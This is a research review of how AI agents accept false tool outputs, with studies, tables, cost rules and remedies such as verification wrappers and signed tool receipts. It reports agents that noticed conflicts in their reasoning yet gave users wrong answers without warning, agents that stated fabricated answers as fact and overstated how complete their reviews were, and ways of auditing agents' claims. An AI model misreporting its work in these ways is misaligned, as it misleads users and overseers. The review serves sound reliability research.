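The way an agent receives a value can also matter. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same false calculations in three ways. The models adopted 40.2% of them when a tool returned them, 1.8% when the user stated them and 3.8% when they appeared as background text. For search results, presentation made little difference, and adoption was slightly higher outside the tool. In the calculation test, the prompt for the tool condition told the models to use the code executor. In the other two conditions, the models had no tool and may have done the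 arithmetic themselves.

*MemToC* (2026) found a similar effect in two of five models. Qwen2.5-7B followed a wrong tool return 35 percentage points less often when it was presented as a retrieved passage, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 11 points less often. The other three models showed no clear change. Tests that put false text straight into the prompt may therefore underestimate how much some agents defer to tools they call.

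### Longer tasks and frontier models

Yang and colleagues also tested agents on tasks closer to ordinary use. In one, agents answered multiple-choice questions about long documents by requesting a report from a sub-agent. The agents adopted the false answer in 94.7% of cases, and the override rate was 91.9%. The override rate probably includes some lucky guesses, because a model choosing at random among four options would get at least two of three attempts right about 16% of the time and would have little reason to stick with a guess.

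On mathematical word problems, the override rate was only 21.4%, even though all the false results had the right sign. Two Gemma models, which could solve about three quarters of the problems without the tool, adopted 2% or fewer of the false results. DeepSeek V4 Flash could solve about as many without the tool but adopted 36.4%, so differences in mathematical skill cannot explain why some models adopted fewer false results.

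Another test combined two tools. In each of its 54 problems, a model had to find a fact about literature, use a table to match that fact to a number, and do a calculation with the number. Six models got over 98% right when both tools worked. When both returned false results, accuracy fell to 26.2% with a sub-agent and a code executor, and to 19.8% with web search and a code executor.

The adoption rates for each tool roughly predict this drop. Agents resisted the sub-agent's false fact about 51% of the time and the false calculation about 45% of the time. If the two were independent, agents would resist both about 23% of the time, close to the observed 26.2%.

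To see whether stronger models had the same problem, the researchers tested four of them on 90 of the search questions:

| Model | Questions on which the agent received the false answer | Questions on which it adopted the false answer | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75 | 39 | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54 | 32 | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65 | 32 | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 90 | 44 | 34.9% |

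These override rates are well below the 56.4% average for the main 14 models, but they are based on too few questions to rank the four models. The 95% interval for Sonnet 5, for example, runs from 14% to 55%.

The adoption rate also doesn't measure how often an agent avoids receiving a false answer. Sonnet 5 adopted 59% of the false answers it received, the highest rate of the four. But it never received the false answer to 36 of the 90 questions, probably because it often answered without searching. Over all 90 questions, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 gave the fewest false answers that had been planted.

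### Doubts that did not reach the user

Agents seldom warned the user that a tool's result might be wrong. Of the final answers that contained a false search result or calculation, 4.2% included a warning. About two thirds of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer, and the share falls to 1.5% without it.

The reasoning that some models write before answering shows that many of these agents had found a problem. Yang and colleagues could read this text in full for two Qwen models. The figures below cover only cases in which the agent went on to adopt a plausible false return:

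| Model and tool | Reasoning mentioned a conflict | Reasoning mentioned the correct value | Final answer warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, code executor | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, code executor | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, web search | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, web search | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0.0% |

These figures leave out cases in which an agent doubted a tool's answer and then rejected it, so they do not show that doubt is useless. Some of the conflicts concerned rounding or formatting. Even so, in nearly three quarters of the calculations where the smaller model adopted the tool's wrong answer, its reasoning contained the right one, and the user received the wrong one with no warning.

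GPT and Gemini models mentioned conflicts less often in most tests, but their developers release only summaries of the reasoning. A summary may omit a doubt that appeared in the full reasoning, so these rates are not comparable with Qwen's.

Yang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three models. The classifiers separated correct from false calculations almost perfectly, even though the models often accepted the false ones. The models' internal activity therefore differed between the two, but the difference could be as simple as a response to an unexpected minus sign.

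Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, found that Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail when it used more words such as "perhaps" after its first search. The model expressed uncertainty but kept following the misleading evidence.

A warning can also come too late. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that cancelled a flight, found no suitable replacement, and only then told the user that rebooking had failed. The report was accurate, but the user had already lost the original seat.

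### Worse off than with no tool

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the user would have done better without the tool, which an adoption rate does not show. They kept the agent and its instructions the same and changed only what the tool returned. It returned correct results in one condition, misleading results in another, and results with no evidence in a third, where the agent had to answer from what the model had learned in training.

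The main test used questions that require facts from more than one page. Its F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. The other two tests used ordinary percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Model | Correct returns | No evidence | Misleading returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about several pages (F1) | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
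| Questions about several pages (F1) | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Checking factual claims | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2% | 67.1% | 11.0% |
| Arithmetic with a calculator | Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 52% | 14% |

In every row, the agent did better with no evidence than with misleading tool results. GPT-4o could answer the most questions from memory, but it had the lowest score of all when the results were misleading.

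In the first three rows, the tool misled agents by returning paragraphs from the wrong pages. These paragraphs did not all support the same false answer, so the low scores do not mean that the agents believed a particular falsehood. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps, which suggests that it kept searching for evidence it did not find. The 11% accuracy on factual claims is also below what blind guessing would normally achieve, so many agents probably failed to reach a verdict.

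The calculator test is closer to the problem of a single wrong number. The researchers changed whole-number results by about 10% and returned the same false value whenever the agent repeated a calculation. This test used only 100 problems and one model. GPT-4o and the three small open models (two versions of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3.1) all date from 2024, so the models in the whole study were already old when it appeared in June 2026.

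### One false return among correct ones

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports much more favourable results. The researchers took runs in which an agent had answered a question correctly, replaced one tool return that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue from there with unaltered tools.

They made 3,175 such runs with three models. The agent still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs they judged. In 54.8% of judged runs, or nearly two thirds of the recoveries, it did so without saying that the earlier evidence was wrong. The choice of runs probably helped the agents, because each had already answered the question correctly with tools that returned correct results.

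The questions came from HotpotQA, the collection that Zhang and colleagues used for their main test, so the kind of question cannot explain why the results are so different. The number of false returns probably explains much more:

| Experiment | False returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, web search | Every search | Agents adopted 68.0% of plausible false answers |
| Zhang and colleagues, plausible but wrong pages | Every search | F1 of 9.5, against 44.8 with correct returns |
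| Zhang and colleagues, honest later searches | First search only | F1 of 39.1, against 44.8 with correct returns |
| *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* | One return | 87.5% of judged runs reached the right answer |

The two middle rows are the best evidence, because the same model answered the same questions in both. When only the first search was wrong, later searches recovered most of the loss, and the agent did much better than it did with no evidence (22.3).

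An agent can recover from one false result without suspecting it. It may search again for another fact, find the correct value on the way, and use the more recent result. This would explain why so many of the recoveries were silent. It also means that a high recovery rate is weak evidence that agents can detect errors.

Checking helps much less when the check returns the same error. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) tested data-analysis agents whose tools gave plausible amounts for the wrong store. When the tool was wrong only once, agents often got uncorrupted data on an ordinary second attempt, even if they hadn't been told to check. When the tool was wrong repeatedly, agents still accepted wrong answers after checking them.

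The agents that Yang and colleagues tested were in the second situation. They often made more calls when tools returned false results, especially to the code executor. But the executor multiplied its output by the same factor every time, so rerunning a calculation seemed to confirm the error, as it did on a faulty Pentium. A program that printed the number 1 would have exposed the factor.

Agents are also more likely to miss a wrong answer that looks plausible. In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence but usually missed evidence that was fluent but wrong. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded, so wrong values raised the rate by only 32 percentage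 points.

*When Tools Fail* (2026) found that recovery rates fell by about 37% when the tool returned wrong content instead of an explicit error. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents on tasks with real files and databases, using nine kinds of fault of varying duration. The agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of 2,100 runs and stated a wrong answer as fact in 6% to 26%. The most harmful pattern began when an agent accepted faulty data the first time it appeared and based the rest of its work on it.

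Noticing an error and avoiding its effects are partly separate. *RITE* (2026) planted silent errors at different points in online shopping tasks. When the error came later, agents noticed it less often but completed the task more often, presumably because fewer steps depended on the wrong value. Wrong categories did the most damage. A wrong product number may conflict with what a tool returns later, but a wrong category such as "blockchain" looks normal unless the agent knows that the customer watches local sports.

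Both kinds of experiment resemble situations agents meet in practice. If a brief server fault disappears on the next call, the high recovery rates are the better guide. An error that five websites have copied from one another will still be there when the agent searches again, so the experiments with persistent errors are closer to that case.

### Whether stronger models defer less

Most comparisons within a model family favour the larger model. These are the adoption rates that Yang and colleagues measured for plausible false returns:

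| Models compared | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 235 billion and 30 billion parameters | 75.7% and 81.9% | 38.6% and 42.2% | 37.9% and 52.2% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion and 12 billion | 66.0% and 78.9% | 22.5% and 61.4% | 20.4% and 21.0% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion and 20 billion | 77.2% and 81.4% | 28.6% and 54.9% | 58.0% and 54.6% |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The larger model did better in eight of the nine comparisons, but often only slightly. The Qwen models also adopted plausible false results from each of the three tools less often when they could reason before answering. For the 30-billion-parameter version, the adoption rate for false search answers fell from 81.9% to 63.1%.

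Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found the opposite trend in much smaller models. Their agents sorted scientific papers into 40 subjects, using a separate neural network that suggested a subject for each paper. The agents' answers matched the network's suggestions 60% of the time with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 97% with 3 billion parameters and 98% with 7 billion.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model, however, would have done better to copy every answer from the network, because its accuracy was 12 to 28 percentage points below the network's. For the 7-billion-parameter model, following the network was usually sensible, because the network was right 30% to 71% of the time, depending on the group of papers, while the model alone was right only 16% to 42% of the time. The prompt told the agents to consult their tools before answering.

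This deference still had drawbacks. The tool offered a second signal meant to show when its suggestion might be wrong, but in 83% of cases the 7-billion-parameter model called the tool once and never checked this signal. Where most linked papers shared a subject, an agent given only a list of those subjects scored 81%, while an agent using the network scored 71%.

The two sets of results can both be right. Nearly all of the increase that Wang and Vemuri observed came between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, while the smallest model of known size that Yang and colleagues tested has 12 billion. A very small model may have to improve before it can follow a tool's output reliably. Beyond that point, a larger model has learned more information that it can compare with the tool's output.

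A model's general ability is still a poor guide to whether it will stop when it should. Liu and colleagues gave 17 models pairs of tasks that were identical except that one task included a detail, such as a tool failure or conflicting evidence, that made it wrong to continue. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in only 59.5% of pairs. Models' success at recognizing when to stop was largely independent of their success at completing tasks.

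These rates may not apply to the leading models of December 2026, because Yang, Zhang, Wang, Liu and their colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The closest evidence is the check on GPT-5.4, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, which covered only web search. There are no comparable results for those four models with sub-agents or code executors either.

### Ignoring a correct return

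An agent can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured this on 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each tool returned a value that differed from the one a model was likely to remember, and the correct response was to use the tool's value.

Seventeen of the 19 models called the tool and then ignored its result in only 0.67% to 5.48% of tasks. The other two, both older Llama 3.1 models, did so in 11.17% (70 billion parameters) and 30.43% (8 billion parameters) of tasks. More commonly, models failed to make a valid tool call at all, in 11.8% to 28.5% of tasks. The best model, Grok 4.3, used the tool properly 86.33% of the time.

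The way a harness delivers a tool's output can also affect whether an agent reports the correct value. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents that ran a water-chemistry simulator, whose reports could exceed 800,000 characters. When the harness put the report in a file instead of the conversation, the agents calculated the correct value about as often but gave it as their answer less often.

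A model that rarely ignores correct returns may still judge returns poorly. The tool in Soni's test was always right, so an agent that accepted every return would never ignore a correct one. The same agent would have an override rate of 100% in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. GPT-5.4 mini comes fairly close to this pattern with search. It ignored 5.5% of Soni's correct returns but adopted 72.0% of the plausible false search answers.

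Measuring judgement requires both correct and false returns for the same questions. Yang and colleagues did this with six models:

| Tool | Right answers with correct returns | Adoption of plausible false returns |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2% | 75.4% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% | 39.0% |
| Code executor | 99.8% | 40.2% |

An agent that always followed its tool would score about 100% in both columns, while one with perfect judgement would score 100% in the first and 0% in the second. The agents were closer to perfect judgement with the code executor than with web search. They could do many of the calculations themselves, but had less to check a search result against.

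## 2024 to 2026: which checks help an agent, and what they cost

Agents accept many false tool outputs, but checking every output is not always worthwhile. Whether a check is worth running depends on how often the tool is wrong, how much harm an error would do, and what the agent can do after rejecting an answer.

### When a check pays

On average, a check pays if it prevents more loss than it causes:

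p·d·r·L > (1 − p)·f·h + c

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the return is wrong | 2% or 0.5% |
| d | Share of wrong returns that the check catches | 0.9 |
| r | Share of those that the agent then repairs | 0.6 |
| L | Loss from an error | 100 |
| f | Share of correct returns that the check rejects | 0.05 |
| h | Loss from rejecting a correct return | 10 |
| c | Cost of running the check | 0.1 |

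The losses can be in any unit, such as cents. With these values, the check pays when 2% of returns are wrong but not when 0.5% are:

| Average per return | p = 2% | p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented | 1.08 | 0.27 |
| Loss from false alarms | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Cost of the check | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Net result | gain of 0.49 | loss of 0.33 |

The check is worth running when the error rate is above about 1.1%. False alarms, where the check rejects a correct return, cost about five times as much here as running it. Without them, the break-even point would be 0.19%. With false alarms included, it falls to about 0.11% if an error would cost 1,000 instead of 100, perhaps because the agent is about to make a payment.

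Few people know a tool's error rate this precisely. Someone would have to check about 270 randomly chosen results from the tool, and find no errors, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.1%.

When errors are rare, a weaker check can be the better choice. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested automatic checks on 9,930 shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) before they ran. The full set of checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. Two simple checks, one of the command's syntax and one of whether the program exists, caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones. With the example's other values unchanged, the simple checks are the better choice unless more than about 3.5% of commands are invalid. In a small pilot study, *VReAct* (2026), simple rules produced eight of the nine corrections.

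*HALLMARK* (2026), a test of software that looks for invented references, found that checks by language models cost about a hundred times as much as checks by fixed rules. Letting the models use tools multiplied the cost by a further two to five, without a matching improvement. The model checks were worthwhile mainly where invented references were common, or where a person could review the flagged references and discard false alarms.

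The example's value of 0.9 for d may also be optimistic when agents check their own work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks. The agents almost always checked their first complete solution. They detected 61.43% of the wrong solutions, repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected, and passed 90.25% of the correct solutions. If every correct solution that did not pass counts as a false alarm, these figures raise the rule's break-even point from 1.1% to about 3.4%. Most first solutions in these tasks were wrong, and accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points from the first solution to the last. These figures come from agents checking their own work, and could be quite different for tool returns.

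Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive a similar rule for choosing between two checks. The stronger check is worth its extra cost only if that cost is no more than the loss from an error, times the chance of an error, times the extra share of errors it catches. (They also reduce the benefit slightly, because the agent may make a new mistake after the check.)

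Their model also shows how errors build up when many agents pass work along a chain. Let g be the chance that an agent adds a new error, and let a check remove a share d of the errors it receives. The share of wrong results then settles at

g / (g + d − g·d)

If each agent adds an error 2% of the time and nobody checks, eventually every result is wrong. Catching half of the inherited errors at each step holds the share of wrong results at 3.9%, and catching 90% only lowers it to 2.2%. A mediocre check at every step therefore provides most of the benefit in a long chain. The model assumes that failures are independent and uses no data from real agents. It also includes checks that rely on the same faulty tool. As suspicion of the tool grows, the best choice can change from such a check to an independent one, or to no check if the independent one costs too much.

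### Instructions to compare, verify or disclose

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the agent's instructions. Yang and colleagues tried three such sentences on six models. The "compare" instruction required the agent to check the tool's result against its own knowledge and the requirements of the task. The "verify" instruction applied only if the result conflicted with either, and required one further call to look for independent evidence against the result. The "disclose" instruction required the agent to report any competing claims to the user and explain which one it had used.

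The table gives the percentage of right answers when the tool returned correct results, and the adoption rate when it returned plausible false ones:

| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, right answers | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search, false answers adopted | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, right answers | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
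| Sub-agent, false claims adopted | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor, right answers | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor, false results adopted | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

"Verify" gave the best balance, because it lowered adoption of false answers for all three tools with almost no loss of accuracy. But agents that followed it still adopted 70% of the false search answers.

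Qwen3-30B accounted for nearly all of the accuracy lost under "compare" in web search, falling from 90.7% to 71.5%. In the false-return test, it received the planted answer on only 204 of 418 questions under that instruction, against 381 under "verify". It probably often compared the question with its internal knowledge and never searched, which would explain the drop, since it answers only 42.3% of these questions correctly without a tool.

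The averages also make "compare" look slightly better than it was. GPT-5.4 mini's adoption rate for false search answers fell from 72.0% to 56.1%, but the instruction also led it to receive false answers to 85 more questions, and it adopted only 13 of those. On the questions where it received the false answer both with and without the instruction, adoption fell only from 70.2% to 67.1%.

The instruction to "verify" helped agents most when they could do the work themselves. It reduced their adoption of false results from 21.6% to 8.0% for additions, but only from 66.6% to 58.7% for logarithms. In the search test, the extra call was unlikely to help because every search returned the same false answer. The instruction might help more when an error affects only some sources.

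"Disclose" had the smallest effect on calculations and sub-agent reports. But it was meant to make agents warn the user, and an answer with a warning can still contain the false value, so the adoption rate is a poor measure of its benefit.

### Labels, further training and steering

A tool's provider could tell agents how far to trust each result. Yang and colleagues labelled false search results and told agents to consider the labels. A "low reliability" label reduced how often agents adopted the false answers from 75.4% to 70.3%, while a "high reliability" label left the rate almost unchanged at 74.9%. Naming a source made little difference, and agents adopted false answers labelled "Wikipedia" (72.4%) about as often as those labelled "X" (71.1%). Without the instruction to consider the labels, no label had a clear effect. The experiment labelled only false results, so it did not measure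 how many correct answers agents would lose if a provider labelled good results "low".

Further training also had mixed results. The researchers trained three models in four ways and measured the change in percentage points on web search, first in accuracy with correct returns and then in adoption of false ones:

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of success with correct returns | −1.2, −1.2 | −11.0, +12.1 | −7.2, −6.1 |
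| The same, plus examples of resisting false returns | −2.2, −4.5 | −8.9, +9.7 | −3.6, +4.4 |
| Pairs of answers, preferring the one that resists | −1.7, −4.8 | −0.7, −1.4 | −0.2, −1.1 |
| Rewards for correct answers | −0.7, −2.5 | +0.2, +2.4 | 0.0, +0.8 |

Only training on pairs of answers lowered adoption of false returns in all three models, and in two of them the drop was small enough to be due to chance. The training sets were small, with 64 examples of resisting a false return and 327 pairs. Qwen3-30B produced the examples, which may be why training on examples of success harmed GPT-OSS-20B so much.

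Larger-scale training may do better. Luo and colleagues let a model produce its own first solution, had a stronger model check and repair it, and trained the first model only on the checking and repairing. Three models improved by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points on the command-line tasks. The method teaches a model to find errors in its own work, so it may not help with false answers from a tool.

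The last remedy was steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. As simple classifiers could tell correct calculations from false ones by this activity, Yang and colleagues measured the average difference between the two and added it to the activity after a tool return. They expected this to strengthen the model's reaction to a false result. For Qwen3-30B, on 100 calculations, the results were:

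| Strength of steering | Adopted the false result | Right answer despite the false result | Right answer with correct returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 23% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 45% | 29% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 18% | 99% |
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 10% |

Weak steering, at a strength of 0.5, helped this model a little by reducing how often it adopted false results. But the model also gave fewer right answers, because 42% of its answers now matched neither the tool's number nor the correct one. The same steering helped Qwen3-30B but reduced Gemma 4 31B's right answers from 17% to 7%.

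The internal signal only separates false returns from correct ones, so it could not produce better answers unless the model also did the calculation. The signal may also be narrow, since the classifiers learned from numbers that the researchers had multiplied or divided and might not recognize a false name in a search result. A harness could use the signal to trigger a separate calculation, but the steering experiment did not test this.

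### What the agent falls back on

Zhang and colleagues found the same limit with a filter that caught every corrupted result, whether they corrupted 30%, 50% or 70% of the results. For each query, the filter drew two results separately and accepted them only if they shared at least half of their words. Otherwise, it returned a message to the agent that there were no results.

The filter also rejected many correct results. It accepted 51%, 23% and 8% of results at the three levels of corruption, close to the 49%, 25% and 9% chances that two separate draws are both correct. If it accepted a result only when both draws were correct, it discarded about 30%, 50% and 70% of the correct results because each was paired with a corrupted one. The filter depended on the two draws failing independently, and would have accepted an error that appeared in both.

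The table compares the filter with a simple warning to the agent that its tools might be wrong. The figures are changes in F1 score on questions that need facts from several pages:

| Remedy | Model | 30% corrupted | 50% corrupted | 70% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Qwen2.5-7B | +4.9 | +2.9 | +5.7 |
| Warning | Llama-3.1-8B | +3.2 | +4.6 | +1.4 |
| Filter | Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 | +3.6 | +5.9 |
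| Filter | Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.8 |

The filter harmed Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 2.9 without evidence and so had almost nothing to fall back on. Qwen2.5-7B scored 22.3 without evidence. At 70% corruption, the filter raised Qwen's success rate by 50 percentage points on the 60 questions it could answer without evidence and lowered it by 5.4 points on the other 240. This split favours the filter on the first group, because the fallback works on those questions by definition. Splitting the questions by other measures of the model's knowledge gave smaller gains in the same direction.

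In the cost rule, a poor fallback means a low r. If the agent can't repair anything, the left side of the rule is zero, even with a perfect detector (d = 1).

An agent with two imperfect sources has a similar problem, because it must decide which to use for each question. Wang and Vemuri wrote a simple rule for their paper-sorting agents. If the papers linked to a given paper mostly shared a subject, the rule used that subject. Otherwise it used the neural network's suggestion. Accuracy changed as follows:

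| Linked papers with the same subject as the paper itself | Always the network | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 71% | 83% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 41% |
| Under 30% | 29% | 18% |
| All papers | 48.1% | 47.5% |

The rule did well when the linked papers were a good guide to the paper's subject and badly when they were not. It could check whether the linked papers' subjects agreed with one another, but not whether they matched the paper's own subject, which the agent had to find out. A first test with one sample had suggested an overall gain of seven points, but the gain disappeared over five samples.

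A perfect choice of source for each paper would have reached 65.6%. Wang and Vemuri also trained a program to choose the source, using the network's confidence and three other signals, but it did no better than a well-tuned version of the simple rule. They estimate that these signals could recover at most about a third of the possible gain. Better selection probably requires new information about each paper rather than a cleverer rule.

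A fallback is also less useful if the model guesses when it does not know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, when it fails to answer correctly. In December 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at certain settings.

Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, at 79%. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, so about 12% of its answers must have been wrong. This means it guessed on more than half of the questions it could not answer correctly. The small model LFM3-1.7B guessed on only 8% of such questions, so a low guessing rate does not mean that a model knows much. An agent that rejects a search result needs both knowledge and a readiness to say "I don't know", because a user can look elsewhere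 after that reply but may have no reason to doubt a confident guess.

### Checking whether an action happened

Some tools take actions, such as sending a message or making a payment. If the action succeeds but the reply is lost, the agent receives an error and may repeat the action. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested a wrapper (code around the tool) that checks the actual state of the system first.

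After an unclear reply, the wrapper waits briefly and reads the relevant record. It reports success if the record shows that the action happened, and tries again if the record shows that it did not. If the result is still unclear, the wrapper waits and reads the record again. Each attempt at the same action carries the same identifying key, so a server that supports such keys can ignore repeats.

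The researchers compared this with an agent that retried without looking, in 300 simulated runs with one small Gemini model:

| Task | Faults | Success: retry only | Success: look first | Repeated actions: retry only | Repeated actions: look first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | Few | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate a customer | Many | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record an invoice | Few | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
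| Record an invoice | Many | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The invoice results show why measuring success alone is not enough. With many faults, the agent that retried without checking first nearly always finished with the right record, but it had repeated an action in three quarters of the runs. The comparison somewhat favors the wrapper, since the researchers had told the other agent to retry without checking and to leave out the keys.

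A separate test suggests that looking matters more than retrying. An agent that looked and then stopped succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for one that looked and retried if necessary, and 58% for one that only retried. Mansoor and colleagues treat the first two results as comparable.

The check can fail if the agent reads a copy of the record that the system has not yet updated, because the agent will then repeat a successful action. The agent also has to compare every field that matters, since an invoice may exist but have the wrong amount. The check takes one extra read and some programming for each kind of action. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) found that such checks made agents' final claims more accurate overall, but made no difference for a GPT model, which already reported uncertain outcomes cautiously.

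### What a signed receipt proves

An agent can also report a call it never made, or misreport what a tool returned. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes that the harness issue a receipt for every call. The receipt records the tool's name, the time, the number of results, some key facts, and short codes calculated from the input and output. The harness signs it with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model cannot forge a receipt. A program then compares the agent's claims with the receipts before the user sees them.

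Basu planted errors in 1,200 agent reports and left 600 others correct. The system found 91% of the errors, rejected 4% of the correct reports, and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. It found 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of wrong counts, but only 82.3% of guesses that agents presented as facts, partly because it relies on the model to label its own guesses. Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula for the signature leaves that number out.

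A receipt proves that a tool call took place and what the tool returned. If a calculator returns the false value 1.813913 for log 65, the harness will still sign a valid receipt for it. Basu acknowledges this limit. Claims that the system marked "fully verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the exceptions came from tools that returned wrong output. That figure doesn't measure how reliable receipts make an agent in general, because the errors were planted in the agents' reports, not in the tools.

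### A check for each kind of tool

The quickest useful test of a calculator is to ask for something with a known answer, such as log 10, which must be 1. This takes one call and never rejects a working calculator. It catches faults that affect every result, such as a wrong factor or the wrong kind of logarithm, but misses faults that affect only certain numbers, like the Pentium's. For an important result, the agent can also reverse the calculation. If 81 × 65 gives 5265, then 5265 ÷ 65 should give 81.

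The agent should compare these numbers itself. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the fault changed numbers only after a program had printed them, so a program that compared them internally and printed only "passed" would have missed it. Neither test reveals whether the agent entered the wrong numbers. If the calculator gets the known answer wrong and the agent cannot do the calculation reliably without it, the agent should tell the user that the calculator has failed and leave out its result.

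Suppose an agent uses a data API, an interface through which programs request data, to get store 14's sales for 3 March in pounds. It can first check that the reply gives that store, date and currency, and that the separate amounts add up to the total. These checks need no further call, and they catch a reply about the wrong store if the reply correctly identifies that store. They miss a wrong amount under the right label, and they miss data from the wrong store if the tool copies the requested store number into the reply.

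If the reply has no such fields, the agent can request a record whose value it already has from another source. If a field still conflicts with the request after a second call, the agent should stop and tell the user which field it is. Before a payment or a deletion, it should also stop if no source outside the API supports the amount, because the possible loss is large and hard to reverse.

**After a web search**, the agent should first check that the result is the right kind of answer and applies to the right date. This takes almost no effort and would reject "11" as an answer when the question asks for a chancellor's name. The next easiest check is to search once more in different words, aiming for a source with a different origin. The harness can also refetch the address of any page the agent cites. Basu puts the delay from such cross-checks at 200 to 500 milliseconds and reports that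 the system caught 78.4% of invented sources.

These tests miss an error that the second source copied from the first. Asking more agents does not help if they all read the same page. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Kurni, 2026) points out that a large majority among such agents can reflect a single mistake. When independent sources disagree, the agent should give the user both values and their dates. When it finds only one origin for an important fact, it should name that origin and say it found no confirmation.

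When a sub-agent reads a document for an agent, the agent can ask it to quote the passage behind each important claim, and the harness can search the document for those words. This catches invented quotations and takes much less work than reading the whole document. It doesn't catch cases where the sub-agent misunderstands a real passage or leaves out something important.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents that had to use sub-agents with agents that could not, in 1,200 runs with six models. The agents with sub-agents covered more of the material, but when their review was incomplete, their reports were still often misleading about how complete it was. The harness can find unread files by comparing the list of assigned files with its record of the files the sub-agent opened. An opened file may still have been read carelessly, so this check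 gives only an upper limit on what the sub-agent covered.

For long tasks, a more thorough check may be worth the extra resources. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that breaks an agent's finished work into separate claims, tests them, and reports the evidence and anything it could not settle. On 445 recorded runs, it judged success more accurately than the best system that only gave a score. Someone who disagrees with its verdict can repeat the tests.

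If the sub-agent used another sub-agent, the second sub-agent's work must be checked too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that each agent verify the work of the one below it and pass up a signed statement. The agent at the top then checks the work it received and the statement about the work beneath it. A signature shows who approved the work but, like a tool receipt, doesn't show whether the work is right. If a quotation is missing from the document, or some files remain unread after a second request, the agent should tell the user which claims or files are affected.

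### When someone chooses the false value

Most of these tests work against accidents, which tend to produce unusual values. Suppose a supplier's invoices are usually about £1,000, and an agent accepts anything from £900 to £1,100. A misplaced decimal point gives £100 or £10,000, and the agent rejects both. But someone who wants to overcharge the company can ask for £1,090, and the agent will accept it.

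The share of errors caught, d, falls to nearly zero when a person knows or can guess the accepted range and keeps false values within it. The check still costs as much to run and still rejects some honest invoices, so the cost rule no longer justifies it as a defence against fraud. Narrowing the range limits how much the person can take but causes more false alarms. The chance of an error, p, also stops being a stable property of the tool, because the person can wait until a false value is worth most.

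Fixed arithmetic tests have the same weakness. Casting out nines misses any error that is a multiple of nine, so someone who knows the test can introduce an error that passes. Agents' judgement of what looks plausible protects them no better, since they adopted plausible false search answers far more often than obviously misplaced ones.

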